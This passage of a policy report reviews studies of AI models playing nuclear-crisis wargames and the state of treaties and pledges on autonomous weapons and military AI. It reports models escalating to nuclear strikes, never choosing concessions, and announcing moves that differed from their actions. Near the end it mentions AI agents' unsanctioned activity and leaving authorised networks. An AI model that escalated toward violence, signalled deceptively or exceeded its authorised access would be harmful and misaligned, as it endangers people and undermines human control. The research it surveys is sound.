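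Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The comparison with human players is still valuable because most later studies of models in nuclear crises don't include one.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for up to 40.

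On each turn, a model chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each action from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. A limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, and a threat to destroy major cities scored 850.

At least one side reached 450 on the escalation scale in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) and 850 in 16 of them (76 per cent). In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions, and the mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis. Across 268 nuclear moves, ranging from hints to strikes, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

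GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. It reached 450 in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also described different crises. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have made it seem much more restrained than it proved to be.

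The 95 per cent figure may include games with no nuclear strike, because Payne labels every action at 450 or above as tactical nuclear use, even though the actions at 850 and 950 are threats. The figure also describes whole games. Models chose an action at 450 or above only 28 times before the last turn of a game.

A newspaper headline claimed that AI models were more willing than people to start a nuclear war, and the AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) called the headline accurate. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't support that comparison.

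### Three turns of one game

In one game, GPT-5.2 and Gemini played a scenario called Regime Survival. The prompt told each of them that the opponent wanted to overthrow its government, that its leaders would face prison or execution if it lost, and that the game would end after 20 turns. The prompt mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons but added that "all options must be considered".

At the start of each turn, a model received information on which side was ahead on territory, an estimate of both sides' conventional and nuclear strength, and a record of what the opponent had announced and done over the last five turns. It wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides chose simultaneously, and neither received the other's new signal until the next turn.

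| Turn | What GPT-5.2 announced | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same (175) |
| 18 | Threaten the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons (350) | A full-scale conventional assault (80) |
| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | The same (725) |

By turn 19, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory and had almost no time left. In its written reasoning, it described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini's reasoning mentioned that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced and that Gemini held a 95 per cent share of nuclear strength. Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack (100).

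The game software then compared the two actions. It gave territory to the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and reduced both sides' forces. Any action at the nuclear level also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. On this turn, an accident turned GPT-5.2's limited strikes into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities (1,000), and the game ended. In some footnotes, Payne describes GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war, but in the main text attributes both of its all-out attacks to accidents. Only Gemini deliberately chose an all-out attack, in another game.

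A side won outright when its lead reached five points. The rules counted an all-out nuclear attack as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn, so a model could destroy the other side's cities and win. Because signals appeared after a delay, Gemini couldn't react to GPT-5.2's warning on turn 19. Real leaders can often see preparations for an attack or telephone each other.

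Accidents affected 18 of the 21 games. The prompts included the option of telling opponents about an accident, but no model ever explained that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

### Do the rules cause the escalation?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much less escalation in their own games. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute and could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu.

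In the first version of League and Dawson's wargame, the players set their own aims. They held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one state new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the researchers told that state's players to resolve the dispute on their state's terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

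League and Dawson suggest that the goals a game sets, rather than the models themselves, may cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and accept that they can't tell whether the goals or the free-form moves explain the difference from Payne's results. To find out, they propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing the goals and the move format separately.

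No model conceded in Payne's wargames, and the scoring and scenario text are more likely reasons than the list of available actions. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, so a model choosing at random would have conceded on about 27 per cent of its turns. But the side that escalated further gained territory, and in one scenario the models were told that backing down would make allies defect. These conditions encourage escalation but don't make it inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played that same scenario against itself for 40 turns, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

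### What the models have read

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) identifies training texts as a plausible cause of escalation by AI models. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach the texts that models learn from. Fiction may add to the problem, since crises that end quietly make less exciting stories.

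Panda and Reddie admit that their explanation is uncertain, and nobody has tested it by training similar models on different texts. Their explanation is also compatible with League and Dawson's, because a model may have learned from strategy books how to win a nuclear confrontation and may use that knowledge only when told to win.

Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the game. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there is no real case to compare with a model's behaviour in one.

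Payne has a different explanation for GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer cautious, diplomatic language. He suggests that this training makes a model slower to escalate without ruling escalation out, but he can't prove it without access to OpenAI's training details.

Panda and Reddie object more broadly that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Payne's results are therefore much more useful as a warning about software that might advise leaders than as evidence for theories of how leaders act.

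### The same question, different answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models' answers vary. Researchers from CSIS and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied which country the model advised and how the text described the danger. They gave every version to eight models five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

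The escalation questions had five options:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

Baidu's ERNIE chose one of the two nuclear options least often, 8 per cent of the time, and GLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, did so most often, at 23 per cent. Random choice would have produced 40 per cent. Most of the models' nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model, at 1.9 per cent, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58 per cent.

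These low rates don't necessarily contradict Payne's high ones, because a long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. If each choice carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, a game with 30 choices would include at least one nuclear strike about 44 per cent of the time (1 − 0.981³⁰ ≈ 0.44). Choices in a real game affect one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

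All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Part of this variation comes from shuffling the options and from a setting that makes each answer somewhat random. But a staff officer who asks a model once would not know whether asking again would produce different advice.

The models' choices also depended on the details of the question. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which could reflect either bias or a reasonable view of that country's position. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

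All but one of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in escalation. An armed force that replaces one supplier's model with another's may therefore change the advice its staff receive in a crisis, even if the rest of the platform stays the same.

The benchmark tested several models that Payne had not, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only GPT-5.2 was in both studies. The benchmark doesn't show whether newer models are more restrained, because answering a single question differs from playing a long game. Payne expected that newer versions would soon replace the models he tested, and thought they might behave differently.

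### From head of state to target list

Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He expects AI to do work such as selecting targets and assessing the risk of escalation. An agent that ranks rocket launchers doesn't bargain with an enemy leader or choose between war and surrender, so it could behave very differently from a model playing a president.

Such an agent could still cause escalation by recommending an attack on equipment that the enemy's nuclear forces also use. Researchers could test for this by giving the agent a realistic list of targets that includes some of this equipment and checking whether the agent flags it. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues ran this test.

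The absence of concessions in Payne's games may matter more for an agent that drafts options. Its list might include an air strike, a blockade and a cyberattack but omit an offer to withdraw, even though that could be the option most likely to end the crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, similarly argues that AI will matter most by affecting how people think about escalation.

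Researchers need games in which people receive AI advice and decide whether to follow it to measure that effect. League and Dawson want wargames to include teams that mix people and AI. A researcher could adapt Lin-Greenberg's method by giving some teams options from a model and others options from a human staff, then comparing how far each team escalates.

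## What limits have states agreed on, and could they hold?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and on 21 November 2026 states failed to agree to negotiate one. They were meeting in Geneva for the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. They agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, government experts will develop the text and recommend its legal status, and it could still become a binding protocol.

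The experts' new task goes slightly further than their previous one. Their 2023 mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They may now write the instrument itself, but its nature is still undecided.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Under the convention's consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member objects, so one state can block what the other 127 want. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how this worked in Geneva. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included weaker alternatives to both "negotiate" and "protocol". Supporters of a treaty then gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and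 the United States. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three they had all been removed.

Løvold, whose publisher campaigns for a treaty, blames both countries. But diplomats told The Guardian that Russia stalled on purpose while the American delegation looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). The two accounts could both be true, because the United States had no need to block a treaty that Russia was already blocking.

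Three weeks earlier, on 29 October, 163 states had voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and that nine abstained, including China and Iran. The committee decides by majority, but its resolutions are only recommendations.

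Support for a treaty is also weaker than the vote suggests. In Geneva, about 100 states wanted binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a voluntary agreement. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding text, while a smaller group including Austria, Brazil and Mexico wanted a treaty within one year. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, a position that a French researcher quoted by Excélsior calls calculated ambiguity.

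Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and opponents of a new protocol argue that this is enough. But a new protocol could settle how much a commander must know about a target that a machine will choose later, which existing law leaves open.

Supporters could negotiate a separate treaty without the countries that object, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. But Russia, China and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving it. The convention's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has lasted better, partly because states adopted it before armies relied on such weapons, but it is too late to do the same for drones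 that choose their own targets.

### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict or control, and those designed or used to attack people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and number of attacks. It would also ban their use where civilians are present and require supervision by someone who can switch the weapon off.

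| System | Under the ICRC proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches for soldiers and attacks them | Banned | It targets people |
| Munition that can widen its own target list in flight | Probably banned | Its users can't predict what it will attack |
| Harpy, which attacks radars | Restricted, and perhaps in need of changes | Its targets are military objects, but nobody can recall it |
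| Drone with last-stage guidance | Not covered | A person selects the target |
| Agent that drafts a strike order for approval | Not covered | It doesn't apply force |

The proposal therefore wouldn't cover an agent that only recommends targets, however little time the reviewer has, but it would cover the same agent if a force connected it to artillery and let it fire. A draft definition that the Geneva experts discussed in March is similar. It covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in.

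States came closer to covering recommendations in September, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. An earlier draft would have required a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates removed that requirement during about 15 hours of amendments. The requirement would have addressed hurried approval more directly than either of the ICRC's bans, but only if it had also specified what a check involves.

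### Nuclear command

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement created no legal duty and no inspections. It also covers only the decision itself, so either country could use AI to detect an attack or propose a response.

American law goes a little further than the Lima pledge. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires deliberate human action, but it set no penalty. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions. Their promise is broader than the Lima pledge because "informing" covers some of the work that comes before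 a decision. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not known to have made a comparable formal pledge.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had a chance to extend these promises when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi said that "every effort must be made to prevent nuclear war", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). But the three leaders agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks, as NPR reported in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The three have no known agreement on AI in nuclear command.

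Outsiders can't verify any of these pledges, so they depend on each government's own wish to keep control of its nuclear weapons.

### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments described the agreement in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, had led a first session that month. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next would follow by November. Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) gives the date as 27 November, so the second session had not yet taken place as of 22 November.

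Trump and Xi themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is a different limit. The first would seem to rule out a ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles, while the second would allow it unless shooting down a missile counts as a major action.

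China's version is vaguer. Its state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details. The military promise therefore rests on one official's account of a conversation, and neither side has published a text that the other could cite if the promise were broken.

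American policy was also moving in the opposite direction. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the American delegation in Geneva mentioned the leaders' talks on human control but still opposed a binding treaty. A government can consistently favour human control and oppose a treaty, but it then remains free to decide for itself what human control means.

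### Voluntary texts and the defence act

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Endorsers promise to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their lives, train operators not to trust them too much, and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. The declaration is broader than the ICRC proposal because it covers decision-support software as well as weapons, but nobody checks whether endorsers keep their promises. The first version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, which the United States removed when it revised the text that November.

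The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed the Seoul text in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the declaration. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, the Netherlands and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. A voluntary text may still help allies agree on common procedures, but this one places no commitments on the two countries with the most advanced military AI.

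Congress could impose firmer limits on American forces through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. The Senate committee's version would require human judgment in planning attacks with AI, but the full Senate had not yet voted on it in mid-November. This rule would bind the armed forces rather than their suppliers. It is not yet settled whether the final act will give AI companies duties or limit the government's power to exclude them, as it excluded Anthropic. Frudd reports that two other Senate bills, which Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced in June to protect human accountability and soldiers' skills, have not passed either.

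### Why an inspector can miss the difference

Under New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could visit the other's bases up to 18 times a year and count the warheads on a chosen missile. Autonomy is harder to inspect because it can depend entirely on software. A drone that picks out a truck itself can have the same camera, computer and warhead as one that follows a truck marked by its pilot.

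Suppose a treaty bans drones that pick their own targets, and a state secretly loads forbidden software on 50 of its 1,000 drones. If inspectors examine the code on 20 drones chosen at random, they have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). That would deter many governments. But if the state can restore the permitted software an hour before the inspectors arrive and reload the forbidden version after they leave, the chance of finding a violation falls to almost zero, however many drones they examine.

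States also have good reasons to refuse such inspections. An enemy who has read a drone's recognition software can learn which paint or netting will fool it. Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to predict what a neural network will do, since its developers often can't.

Inspecting a munition's hardware can provide some evidence of whether it can be recalled. Inspectors could confirm that it has a radio for receiving a recall order, which the Harpy lacks. They couldn't be sure the software would obey the order, but they could identify munitions that have no way to receive one.

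### What states could still check

States can verify a treaty without inspecting a weapon's code if the treaty regulates behaviour they can observe. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep clear of each other and not simulate attacks. Each captain could see whether the other complied. States could similarly agree that armed drone boats will stay two kilometres from crewed warships and never jam a vessel for following them. Such a rule would apply whether a person or software was steering, and a navy could detect a breach with its own radar. The rule could prevent some of the clashes that make autonomy dangerous, though it wouldn't limit autonomy itself.

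Logs can help investigators after something has gone wrong. Each day, a force could run its targeting log through a program that produces a short code, called a hash, and deposit the hash with a neutral body. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents, but changing even one entry would produce a different hash. Investigators who later received the log could recompute the hash and check whether anyone had changed the log since the deposit. The method can't show that the log was complete when the hash was made, and a government could still refuse to release the log. It would be most useful when the government itself wanted others to believe an inquiry's findings.

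Governments can exchange test methods more easily than test results. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these practices could help both sides avoid failures neither wants, such as an agent leaving its authorised network, but it can't prove that the tested version is the one in service.

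The incident channel could help if a company's AI agents broke into the other country's networks. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, calls a hotline for such cases "a step in the right direction". But a call would help only if officials had already agreed what counts as an incident and who answers. Even then, the other side might not take the call, as when China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Washington also can't warn Beijing about an incident that the company hasn't noticed or reported, and OpenAI took about two months to discover the full extent of its agents' unsanctioned activity in 2026.

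### Do the rules bind companies?

The Geneva mandate, the nuclear pledges, the Political Declaration and the REAIM texts are commitments by states, and no international text on military AI binds a company directly. Employees can be guilty of war crimes, and companies must follow their contracts and national law, but a supplier breaks no international rule on autonomy by updating a weapon's software or cutting a service. No agreement between states covers the intermittent throttling of Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, which the Straits Times reports SpaceX has done.

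Export controls bind companies. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Such controls can slow a rival's development of military AI, but they don't limit how much authority a military gives its AI.

A treaty can regulate companies through national law. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must make its bans enforceable against their own citizens and firms, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants. A protocol on autonomous weapons could similarly require each member to make its suppliers record every update that changes how a weapon selects targets, and report any agent that exceeds its authorised limits. Inspectors couldn't catch every hidden update, but a company's engineers would know about many of them, so a cheating state would have to keep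 those engineers quiet.
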